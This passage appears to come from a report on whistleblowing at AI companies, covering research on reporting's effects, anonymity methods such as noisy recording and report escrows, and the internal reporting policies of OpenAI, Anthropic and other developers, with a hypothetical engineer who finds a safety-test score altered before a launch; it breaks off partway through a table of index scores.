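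Some companies behave better after an allegation. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, used complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, which also handles complaints of retaliation against whistleblowers. According to Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, he compared 317 large listed companies that were the subject of such complaints between 2003 and 2010 with similar companies that, as far as he knew, were not. The companies with complaints then misreported their finances less and took a less aggressive approach to tax, and the difference lasted at least two years. Wilde thinks this is because managers who know that someone has spoken up expect regulators to look at them more closely.

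The comparison can't rule out other explanations. If employees tend to complain when misconduct is at its worst, some improvement would follow anyway. POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct* points out that Wilde's sample also leaves out whistleblowing that never led to an OSHA complaint, such as cases where the company listened and nobody suffered retaliation. The authorities may also have caused some of the change. Heese (2020) found that companies accused of defrauding the government improved their internal controls and board independence after the Justice Department intervened in a whistleblower's case.

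A study of workplace safety has a stronger design, and its subject is closer to AI safety than accounting is. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) uses a cutoff that OSHA applied when deciding whether to issue a press release about a facility that had broken safety rules. Facilities just above and just below such a cutoff should be much alike, so later differences probably result from the press release. After a press release, whistleblower tips from nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15%. OSHA then carried out more inspections and found more violations, and fewer workers were injured. The press releases may also have frightened managers into fixing hazards before anyone complained, in which case the tips account for only part of the improvement. Still, this is better evidence that reports prevent physical harm than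 any simple comparison of companies with and without whistleblowers.

### Internal reports and later lawsuits

A company would rather hear about a problem before investors and regulators do. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) examined the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies. They had no names or text from individual reports, so they used three measures of how actively each company used its system, including the number of reports from employees. They compared companies one standard deviation apart, roughly the gap between an average company and one more active than five-sixths of the others.

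In their 2018 draft, the more active company had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. If the less active company paid $50 million in settlements over those three years, the more active one would have paid about $10 million less. The researchers found no evidence that active use of the internal system led to more reports to regulators, which a company might fear if it thinks hotlines encourage complaints.

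These findings contradict the view that more reports mean more wrongdoing, because the companies with the most reports should then also have had the most lawsuits. Stubben and Welch conclude that managers use the reports to deal with problems early. But a well-run company may both encourage reporting and give people fewer reasons to sue. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also more profitable and older, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less. Researchers can adjust for profits and age, but adjusting for a chief executive's willingness to listen to bad news is much harder. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to improve reporting at randomly chosen companies and leave the others unchanged.

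Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that this study's data also came from NAVEX, so the study is not independent of the vendor's benchmark. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which urges the companies to publish their reporting policies, cites a 2020 version covering nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed companies. That version also linked more internal reports to fewer and smaller government fines. Because so many hotline reports concern workplace conduct, some of the savings may come from settling ordinary employment disputes before they reach court. Those savings would be little evidence about the effect of reports on dangerous products.

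### Who finds the frauds that become public

If employees stayed silent, someone else might still find the wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who first exposed frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and excluded smaller and foreign companies, cases that were dismissed or settled for under $3 million, and a few other groups, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles on each to identify who had exposed it.

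Employees exposed 17% of the frauds. The media and regulators outside the financial markets each exposed 13%, external auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees exposed more than auditors did, even though checking the accounts is an auditor's job. Dyck and colleagues attribute this partly to employees coming across evidence in their normal work that outsiders would have to search for.

These percentages cover only the frauds that came out, and nobody knows who would have been best placed to find the rest. An employee may also have secretly tipped off a journalist who then got the credit. Internal reports rarely show up in such data. Sherron Watkins warned Enron's chairman about the company's accounts, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal because its reporting started the public scandal. If a warning led a company to correct its accounts quietly, there would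 probably have been no lawsuit, and without a lawsuit the case could not have entered the sample.

The researchers also found that share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the revelation. They used this figure to check their dates. It isn't a fair estimate of what exposure costs a company, because law firms file these suits when a share price drops sharply, and a sample of suits will therefore contain mostly companies with large drops.

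### Six named cases in technology companies

AIWI reviewed the cases of six named whistleblowers. Most worked at large technology companies, and only one case concerns a company devoted mainly to AI. AIWI found that all six tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change followed at the company in each case.

The changes that followed these reports varied widely. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking Google to explain Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine it was building for China, then resigned and campaigned against it. Google later ended the project. Shane Jones warned about violent and sexualised pictures from Microsoft's image generator, and eventually went to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features. Timnit Gebru's manager had approved her research on the risks of AI, but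 Google executives blocked its publication. She was forced out, and Google later set up a responsible AI unit.

According to AIWI, Lukasz Krupski's safety reports about Tesla contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement helped expose terms that the company then dropped. Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents, and AIWI mainly emphasizes her influence on European and British online safety laws.

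The review can't show how often internal reporting works, because it includes people who went public after internal reporting had failed. Suppose 1,000 employees each raise a concern internally. Companies resolve 900 of the concerns, 94 employees give up, and six go public. A researcher who knew only about those six would see six failures of internal reporting, and would see the same six if companies had resolved none of the other 994 concerns.

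AIWI's review also can't show that speaking up usually changes a company. AIWI looked at more than 70 cases and published 22, the six with named insiders and 16 in which anonymous insiders went to journalists. Cases that had an effect are easier to find and more tempting to write up. AIWI also relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their accounts, so it is hard to tell which changes the companies had already planned. The finding that people try internal channels first is better supported, because it fits what journalists and regulators have seen. AIWI cites the SEC's 2021 report, which found that three-quarters of the people who received its whistleblower awards had first raised the matter internally. Those people are also a select group, because the SEC pays only for information that leads to successful enforcement.

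### Does good internal reporting pay for itself?

IZA World of Labor's *Promoting internal whistleblowing in organizations* presents the economists' case that a company avoids legal costs, fines and damage to its reputation when it hears of misconduct early. This is probably right for ordinary misconduct. One investigator costs little compared with a large settlement, so even if good management explains most of what Stubben and Welch found, the rest could cover the investigator's cost.

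Other evidence for the claim is weaker. AIWI cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, another vendor of reporting systems. Of the companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said they had uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their whistleblowing channels. That percentage leaves out any losses the companies never discovered. At the time of AIWI's comparison, no major AI company published figures on the outcomes of the reports it received, so outsiders could not check whether reporting saved these companies money.

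The claim is least reliable for the dangers that make AI companies unusual. Suppose each company has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Over three years, we would expect 0.27 catastrophes among 900 companies, with about a 76% chance of none. If none occurred, the lawsuit data would show no benefit even from a reporting system that would have prevented every catastrophe.

The company would also pay for only part of the harm. Suppose an unsafe launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 billion of harm, and the company would pay for 1% of it because most victims could not prove their claims or the company would go bankrupt first. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company's expected share is only $100,000. Rescoring the saved answers might cost $20,000, so it makes commercial sense even for a selfish company. If removing the danger instead took a week's delay that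 cost $5 million, society would benefit overall but the company would lose money.

A company might bear much more than 1%, because customers could leave after a disaster and a government could shut it down. An executive who takes those risks seriously also has a selfish reason to delay. But she would have to justify a sure loss this quarter by pointing to a danger that has never cost the company money, while a competitor may be about to launch.

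Reporters also suffer harm that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged being fired, pushed into resigning or given significantly different duties. Krupski won both of his legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI says he remains unemployed. A company that counts only its own savings will spend too little on protecting the people whose reports produce them.

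## Anonymity, confidentiality and pooled reports

A company can punish managers who retaliate against a reporter, but only after they have harmed her. It can also try to prevent retaliation by keeping them from learning who she is. If her report is confidential, the recipient knows her name but must not pass it on, and if it is anonymous, the recipient doesn't know her name. A report can be confidential to one recipient and anonymous to another, for example if she tells a lawyer who she is and the lawyer takes her concern to the company without naming her.

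Confidentiality fails when someone breaks a promise to keep a reporter's name private, or when the rules let more people see the name than the reporter expected. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), only the European Union appendix of OpenAI's policy mentions asking for consent before sharing a reporter's identity, so staff elsewhere can't tell whether the same rule protects them. A manager may also identify an anonymous reporter from what the report contains.

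### Questioning someone without knowing her name

An anonymous letter leaves the investigator with nobody to question. A hotline run by an outside vendor can solve this with a private mailbox:

1. The engineer opens the vendor's website on her own phone and describes what she saw.
2. The website gives her a random password and doesn't ask for her name.
3. The vendor forwards her text to the company's investigator.
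4. The investigator posts a question in the mailbox, such as which file contained the 14 and when she opened it.
5. She logs in again, reads the question and answers it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer anonymous channels with two-way messaging, and the EU's AI Office has a similar inbox for external reports. If a whistleblower leaves no contact address, the channel's operator can't tell her that a question is waiting, and the investigation may stall if she loses her password or stops checking.

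Even when the mailbox works, a question that could be answered in five minutes by phone may take two days, which matters when the launch is nine days away. The investigator also can't judge whether an anonymous whistleblower was in a position to see the score. The whistleblower may leave out her best evidence, such as what someone said in a meeting of three people, because it would identify her. And if the company doesn't know who she is, it can't watch for retaliation against her.

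This matters more when the case rests on the reporter's word. Another team can rescore the saved answers just as reliably without knowing who reported the problem. If she had overheard a manager ordering the change, her account would be the main evidence, and an investigator would need to know where she was and what she could hear. Even a weak anonymous report may be better than none, because some people who report anonymously would otherwise say nothing.

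An anonymous reporter can also lie to hurt a rival at little personal risk, but anonymity removes one motive for lying. In the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, some employees invented reports to save their jobs. An anonymous report can't do that, because the employer doesn't know whose job to protect. People may still lie out of spite or ambition, but an investigator can limit the damage by checking the files before revealing the name of the accused to anyone.

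### Why anonymity is thin at an AI company

A complaint about sales targets at a large bank could come from thousands of people, but the engineer is one of only five possible sources. Computer logs may shorten that list. If they show that only two of the five opened the file containing the first score, a manager with access to the logs has two suspects. If he also knows which of the two changed the score, the other is his only suspect.

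TIME reports that technology companies and governments can now suppress whistleblowing more easily by keeping information in silos, installing monitoring software on employees' phones and computers, and using AI to look for unusual behaviour. Silos make whistleblowers easier to identify because fewer people know any given fact. If the anonymous account of OpenAI using ChatGPT to search staff messages is accurate, it shows how quickly a company could narrow down the suspects.

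AI companies have to keep logs to catch people stealing model weights, but they can decide who may search those logs and require a written reason for each search. The manager of the team under investigation shouldn't be able to look up who opened the relevant files.

The investigation can also expose the engineer. If someone asks the five people on Monday why a 14 became a 6, all five will know that day that one of them reported it.

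### Making the company's response unpredictable

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this problem with game theory. In our case, its three players would be the company, a manager who may have misbehaved and an employee who knows about it. The manager can threaten to punish the employee if the company intervenes. If the company investigates only after a report, he can tell from an investigation that she reported. The threat is also easy to make, because he never has to carry it out while she keeps quiet. A company that responds too reliably to reports may therefore stop receiving them.

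Their solution is to make the response partly random. Suppose the company investigates every team with a report and also one in five of the others. An investigation then doesn't prove that anyone made a report. If the manager punishes the employee after every investigation, he will sometimes punish her for a report she never made, so keeping quiet protects her less. He also has to carry out his threat more often, which takes effort and may get him caught. The drawback is that the company has to carry out some investigations that no one asked for.

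An AI company could do something similar by having another team rescore a random fifth of its safety tests before each launch. When the engineer reports, the company adds her test to the sample, and whoever changed the score sees what looks like a routine check. This works only if the company also checks tests that nobody has complained about, and if the people rescoring don't mention the 14. The rescoring takes little staff time if each check lasts a day, but much more if each lasts a month.

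### Adding noise to the records

The company can add the same kind of randomness to its records. Suppose it asks 1,000 employees whether anyone has pressed them to change a safety result in the past year. The computer keeps every "yes" but changes 20% of the "no" answers to "yes".

If 50 people (5%) answer "yes" and 950 answer "no", the computer turns 190 of the "no" answers into "yes". The records then show 240 people, or 24%, reporting pressure. Only 50 of those 240, about 21%, actually did. A manager who steals the file and assumes that someone marked "yes" reported pressure will be wrong nearly four times out of five.

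The company can still work out how common the problem is. If t is the true share of "yes" answers and R is the recorded share, then R = t + 0.2(1 − t), so t = (R − 0.2)/0.8. Here R is 0.24, so t = (0.24 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.05, the correct 5%.

This works less well in small groups, where chance matters more. If the computer decides separately for each of 100 employees whether to change a "no", the estimate will typically be off by about five percentage points, which makes it nearly useless when the true rate is 5%. The error falls to about one point if the computer picks exactly 20 of the 100 people in advance and records a "yes" for each of them whatever they answer. But this protects employees less. If a manager knows that the computer picked one person in a team of five, and he sees two "yes" answers, he knows that at least one person really complained.

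The statistician Stanley Warner proposed an older version in 1965, in which each person privately rolls a die and answers "yes" on certain numbers regardless of the truth. But frightened people often answer "no" even when they roll one of those numbers, so a "yes" becomes incriminating again. A computer adds the noise no matter how frightened people are, but they have to trust whoever runs it.

### The experiment with garment workers

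*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested noisy recording in phone interviews with 2,245 workers at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Some workers, chosen at random, answered an ordinary survey. For others, the computer changed one in five "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewer explained this beforehand. The researchers dropped 102 interviews, nearly all because one interviewer had not followed the procedure.

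The table gives the results after the researchers had removed the effect of the noise.

| | Reported in the ordinary survey | Increase with noisy recording | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

Two gentler measures, chatting with workers to build trust and not asking which team they belonged to, had no clear effect.

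Some workers may have said "yes" because the procedure confused them, but this can't explain most of the increase. About 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, and when the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. The interviewer's assurance that it was safe to report may also have encouraged people, regardless of the noise. To test this, the researchers asked everyone another sensitive question without noise, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Both groups answered it similarly, which suggests that the noise rather than the assurance caused the increase, although Boudreau and colleagues say they can't be certain.

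The researchers also cannot rule out false accusations. They reasoned that workers who wanted their supervisor's job might lie, and that most of these workers would have at least eight years of schooling, which the factories informally expect of supervisors. They found no consistent difference between workers above and below that level.

In the survey, though, a lie could achieve little, because the manufacturer's executives received only overall statistics. At an AI company where answers could delay a launch or get a manager fired, people would have more reason to lie and managers more reason to intimidate them. Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses to noisy reports, such as sending a manager on a training course or reviewing his work more closely. Firing someone over a record that has a 21% chance of being real would be indefensible. They also describe first adding noise until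 people are willing to complain, then strengthening enforcement without making the reports more revealing. Their experiment covered only the first step.

### Holding reports until they match

Noise protects people by making each report less informative. Another approach keeps the report intact but delays it. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes that a trusted third party hold an accusation and forward it only once an agreed number of others have accused the same person. The paper focuses mainly on sexual harassment, where the first person to complain is often alone in facing attacks on her credibility until others come forward.

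Someone who deposits an accusation in an escrow can't tell whether it is the first or the one that triggers the release, but she knows that if it is released, at least one other will be too. Investigators also have less reason to suspect that the second accuser copied the first, though the two could still have colluded. But some accusations will never be matched, and people who would otherwise have complained directly may deposit their accusation and wait. Ayres and Unkovic therefore want depositors to keep the right to report alone at any time.

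The Bangladesh study gives some idea of how often accusations would match. On teams where at least one worker reported a given kind of harassment, the chance that a second did was 17% for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring several victims would miss most cases. But they calculated these chances from about seven workers per team, and teams averaged 53 members. With noisy recording, 7.7% of workers reported sexual harassment, or about four people in a team of 53. Matches might be much more common in an escrow open to the whole team, provided those four people used it.

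Another objection is that offenders may adapt. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a system that adds accusations together and punishes severely if the total is convincing. In this model, witness reports can become almost uninformative and offences frequent. This is partly because an offender who knows that two accusations will bring severe punishment has an incentive to stop at one victim, so each victim is less likely to be one of several. The result is theoretical and depends on severe punishment, so the problem should be smaller if a match only starts an investigation.

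The nonprofit Psst runs an escrow for employees in technology and government. Psst says that an employee's device encrypts her information before sending it, but leaves her company's name and her area of work readable so that Psst can look for matches. If she has asked to wait for a match, Psst's lawyers decrypt her deposit only when they find one. They then contact each depositor separately, without telling either who the other is. She can also ask for a lawyer immediately, and can stay anonymous if she provides a contact address that doesn't identify her. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that Psst's employees still did the matching and that an algorithm was in development.

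Matching by company and area of work is much looser than matching by the accused person. It could pair someone worried about an altered test score with someone worried about stolen model weights, although neither can confirm what the other saw. A stricter rule would produce stronger matches but fewer of them, and Psst has few deposits. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that 55 employees used a test version of the Safe in Psst's first year. If they came from many different employers, most of them probably had nobody to match with.

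Depositors must also trust Psst's lawyers not to read a deposit early. ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes prototypes from a Harvard lab that would reduce the need for this trust. One splits each encrypted report into fragments held on independent servers, which release them only when enough matching reports have arrived. Another lets an employee prove where she works by sending an email from her work address that looks like a grocery list but contains a unique code. A server checks the email's digital signature to confirm that it came from the company. But the email still passes through the employer's mail system, where an employer who knew what to look for might find it.

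An outside escrow also does little to reduce business disruption. The company can't fix a problem while the report is in the Safe, and after a match the depositors may take it to a regulator or a journalist. If the company's own hotline vendor offered an escrow, matched reports could go to an internal investigator first.

### One event and one witness

Both methods are poorly suited to the engineer's case. Suppose her company has 3,000 employees and she is the only one with anything to report. Noisy recording would add about 600 false records to her real one. The company couldn't tell which record was real, and its estimate of the true rate would be indistinguishable from zero.

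An escrow would hold her report forever if nobody else had noticed the change. Even if three colleagues had also noticed, and each had a 30% chance of depositing a report before the launch, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. About one time in three, the company would launch the model with her warning still in escrow. Reports about someone who harasses colleagues for years may eventually match, but a match after the launch would come too late to stop it, so one report has to be enough to start a check when the concern is a single grave event.

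Pooling is more useful for finding out whether a problem is widespread. If managers often press testers to improve their results, many people will have something to report, and the company can respond with better rules before it knows exactly who did what. AIWI runs an anonymous survey of employees at six leading AI companies, which would be a good place for a question of this kind with noisy recording. To keep outsiders from answering, though, AIWI monitors how respondents move through the survey, and a wary employee may fear that this could identify her.

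### Asking an expert without revealing secrets

A lone witness can at least find out whether her worry is reasonable. In December 2024, AIWI, then called OAISIS, started a service for this called Third Opinion. *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (OAISIS, 2024) describes it as a way for staff at leading AI companies to get anonymous advice from independent experts. Drawing on conversations with more than 50 people in the field, the founders reported in *Launching Third Opinion* that insiders often couldn't test a concern, because few colleagues understood it and confidentiality agreements kept them from describing it to anyone else.

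AIWI's *Third Opinion* sets out a procedure for putting an employee's question to independent experts. The employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and submits it through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. AIWI's staff work with her to refine it and to choose experts who have no connection to her employer. The experts must agree to confidentiality before they see the question. The staff then pass answers and follow-up questions back and forth, and delete everything after 21 days without activity. A court could order the staff to hand over anything they haven't yet deleted, which is another reason to leave out confidential information.

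AIWI tells users to ask themselves whether a knowledgeable teammate who read the question could guess who wrote it. The engineer's question would fail this check if it mentioned a biology score that fell from 14 to 6. She could instead ask when it is legitimate to rescore a safety test after finding a fault in the automatic grader, and what records the team should keep. An expert might reply that a team making an honest repair should keep the original answers, a description of the fault and a record of a second person's approval.

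She could then look for these records in the files she can already access. If she found them, her worry would probably disappear without anyone having to investigate her colleagues. If they were missing, she could make a more specific report. The expert can describe what honest work would look like but can't tell her whether her colleagues were honest.

The answers can take several weeks (three in AIWI's own example). AIWI offers to try to get them faster when time is short, but with nine days left, the engineer shouldn't wait for the experts before she reports.

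## Who receives an internal report and how independent they are

If the engineer reports now, someone inside the company will decide what happens next, and that person may have reasons to prefer the score of 6. Even an honest recipient is independent only if they have no stake in the decision the reporter is questioning, have no duty to defend the company against the reporter, and can take the matter to the board without first asking the executives involved.

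| Recipient | Stake in the decision | Duty to defend the company | Access to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Often high, because he may have made the decision | None formally, but his bosses set his pay | Rare |
| Legal department | Low, unless it approved the launch | Yes | Usually, through the top lawyer |
| Compliance team | Usually low | Less direct, but it may answer to the top lawyer | Depends on whom it answers to |
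| Safety officer | High if he approved the launch | No | Often |
| Ombudsperson | None | None | Depends on the terms of the job |
| Board committee | Lower than for executives, though directors may own shares | Duty to the company, not to its executives | Direct |

Companies differ, but a manager is often the quickest person to ask. If an engineer asks her manager about a changed score and the team did repair the grader, he can probably show her the record in five minutes, but if he changed the score himself, her question alerts him that someone has noticed.

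AIWI cites a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American support organisation, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and needn't tell the government about a complaint. Lawyers can still be useful recipients, because they represent the company, not the person who changed the score. But if the company later dismisses the engineer and she sues, the legal department that took her report will help defend the case. It may also argue that legal privilege keeps its notes on her report out of court. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule this out.

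A safety officer understands the subject better than a lawyer does, but few AI companies describe having one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer, three companies scored 25%, and the median was 0%. Seven companies scored 0% on the role of internal auditors, who could also receive reports. These scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so some companies may have officers or auditors they didn't mention.

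An ombudsperson hears concerns outside the chain of command and usually can't order anyone to do anything. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, rates nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). A company can earn full marks for an "ombudsperson channel" if an outside firm runs its hotline, but a firm that only forwards reports to the compliance team doesn't judge them. In the survey answers the Institute published, no company listed an ombudsperson among the people who may receive reports.

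A board committee can overrule executives, but its members meet only occasionally and need help to tell whether a grader works. A company can combine independence with expertise by splitting the work. For example, a compliance officer could receive the report and ask a biologist from another team to rescore the answers.

### A report at OpenAI

Under the policy that OpenAI adopted in January 2026, an employee can report misconduct to her manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The company then handles the report as follows:

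1. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and chooses a team to lead, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. If the allegation is serious, it may tell the board's audit committee.
3. An investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator or another appropriate team tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a company policy.
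5. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.
6. The reporter gets an update within 30 days of reporting, barring extenuating circumstances, and hears when the company has resolved the matter.
7. For some concerns, including retaliation, someone may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

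The fifth step offers the least independence. OpenAI doesn't say who counts as the appropriate manager, or what happens if that manager wants the model to launch and disagrees with the investigator. Reporting to the security team is also risky for anyone who has copied files as evidence. Security staff investigate misconduct, and OpenAI treats taking documents outside its systems as misconduct unless the law protects it.

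OpenAI handles AI safety concerns differently. It prefers staff to raise them in ordinary discussion, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance and experts on the subject then check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If not, they can pass the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises leadership on the risks of models, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

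OpenAI promises a two-day acknowledgement, a conflict check and a 30-day update for reports of misconduct, but not for these concerns. Compliance tells the reporter when the review has ended, but the review has no deadline. The lack of a conflict check matters most, because the obvious expert on a biology test may be one of the five people who had access to the results.

The engineer's report could be treated as either misconduct or a safety concern. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI policies as misconduct and noncompliance with its safety framework as an AI safety concern. If she writes that the launch summary may understate the model's abilities, Compliance will probably treat this as a safety concern and ask whether the executives are well informed. If she instead writes that someone may have falsified a test result, she is alleging misconduct on the same facts, and an investigator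 should collect the files. She would do best to give both scores and say that somebody has falsified a safety record unless someone properly rescored the test.

Compliance's question about safety concerns is sensible even in her case, because executives who rely on a false score of 6 don't have enough information. But Compliance can discover this only by having someone check the score, and OpenAI doesn't commit Compliance to doing that.

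The current policy improves in some respects on OpenAI's first published version, from October 2024, which was three pages long, directed questions to the legal team and gave no deadlines. The earlier version did, however, ban attempts to find out who had used the Integrity Line anonymously, which the main text of the new policy does not. OpenAI now says instead that it cannot access the metadata that would identify the person. This helps against a technical search but does not stop a manager from asking around.

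### A report at Anthropic

Anthropic has published only part of its whistleblowing rules. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first published version, which covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a broader internal policy, which it has not published, covers breaches of law and of other company rules.

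Anthropic released a revised version to its staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. An employee can now start by asking informally whether something might breach the framework. The engineer could ask what records a team must keep when it rescores a test, and might learn within the hour that the records exist. But if the question reached one of the other four people with access to the results, that person would know it came from her.

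If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can make a formal report, including anonymously through a platform run by the hotline vendor NAVEX. Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. In December 2025 that was Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. Under the first version, a report about the officer's conduct went to the company's president instead. The February revision added more channels, and the policy provides for quarterly updates to the board.

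Kaplan could understand the engineer's evidence without an explanation, which saves time and limits how many people know about it. But the person in charge of a framework may have approved the decision that breached it. Sending complaints about him to the president removes him from the case, but the president is also an executive with an interest in launching models. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, and OpenAI and Google 10. Quarterly updates let directors notice a pattern of complaints, but a board that had its last update a month ago would learn of the engineer's concern long after the launch.

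Like OpenAI, Anthropic separates breaches from other safety concerns. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists an emergency system for incidents of harmful use, an open forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for breaches of the framework. If the engineer's only concern was that a limit of 10 was too lax, she would presumably have to use the forum, where her colleagues could see who was complaining.

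The framework also keeps changing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists version 3.0 in February and four more versions by 8 July. An employee who believes a launch broke the rules must therefore first work out which version applied that day.

### Other companies and the campaign for publication

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and legal experts. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* argues that employees naturally try internal channels first, so everyone is worse off when those channels fail. OpenAI was then the only major AI company that had published its whistleblowing policy. When Anthropic published its own in December, AIWI counted four of the six major companies that still had not.

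Anthropic had faced this request before. In a 2024 discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a commenter argued that publishing the policy would probably draw a few unkind remarks at worst, and suggested that the company could at least show it to an outside auditor who would publish a verdict. An auditor could also examine how the company had handled real cases, which the policy doesn't show.

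By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the other companies it rated had published only fragments or nothing:

- Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and on internal policies.
- Meta has an unpublished policy that it summarises in its code of conduct. It is also writing a procedure for breaches of its AI safety framework and for catastrophic dangers.
- xAI has said that staff may raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies, but has published no policy.
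- Mistral says that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel. Alibaba's code of ethics sends reports to a compliance officer.
- The Institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

Under Meta's planned procedure, every report would ultimately go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They can act quickly, but the Chief AI Officer has about as large a stake in a launch as anyone at the company. For xAI, the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 survey listed managers, HR, the legal department and public authorities as recipients, but not the board.

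Companies describe the people who handle reports as more independent than these arrangements suggest. In the two most recent surveys, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all chose the strongest of three answers about independence, which was that these people can investigate anyone, including senior managers, and bring in outside experts, all without management's approval. But on a 2026 survey question about how investigators get technical expertise, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not tick the option of a budget for hiring outside AI experts without management's approval. If investigators can bring in an outside expert but need an executive to approve the fee, they aren't very independent of that executive.

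### What California requires of the channel

SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to give monthly updates to anyone who reports through its anonymous internal channel, covering the investigation and what the company has done in response. At least once a quarter, the company must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing. It must also remind employees of their rights. The Future of Life Institute lists matching rules on anonymity and monthly updates in Illinois's SB 315.

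| Duty under SB 53 | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's published policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous channel | Integrity Line | Platform run by NAVEX |
| Monthly updates to the reporter | One update within 30 days for misconduct, no schedule for safety concerns | The Future of Life Institute gave 0 out of 10 for feedback within three months |
| Quarterly reports to officers and directors | Not mentioned | Quarterly updates to the board |
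| Accused officers left out | Not mentioned | Separate recipient if the accused is the Responsible Scaling Officer |

These gaps don't prove that either company is breaking the law, because a company may do these things in practice without mentioning them in its policy, as AIWI says of OpenAI. But an employee who reads only the policy won't know that she can expect an update every month. OpenAI appears to go further than the Act in one respect, by not restricting its anonymous channel to employees responsible for critical safety risks.

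The rule on accused officers would do little to help the engineer. She doesn't know who changed the score, so she can't accuse anyone, and an executive who had ordered the change could still receive her report with the quarterly papers. The deadlines are also too long for her case, since the first monthly update could arrive three weeks after the launch. The Act also doesn't require the recipient to be independent, so a company could provide an anonymous channel, meet every deadline and still send each report to the person running the launch.

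### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU's whistleblowing directive and with best-practice principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. The reviewers included a co-founder of Psst and Wim Vandekerckhove, who led the work on the international standard for internal reporting systems. AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI, which replied that it was already revising the policy.

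In a preliminary review of the 2026 version, AIWI found that OpenAI had fully or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. For example, OpenAI gave Compliance the central role, which partly addressed AIWI's objection that the legal team had too much control. But AIWI still couldn't tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers and executives, and found no way for a reporter to appeal.

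The Future of Life Institute's index covers more companies in less depth. The Institute gave each company's policy 29 scores from 0 to 10, sorted them into five categories and averaged the categories. It used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave 0 where it found no information. The table compares the Institute's winter 2025 scores with those it published in July 2026.

| | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Impartial recipient, winter 2025 | Impartial recipient, summer 2026 |
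|---|---|---|---|---|
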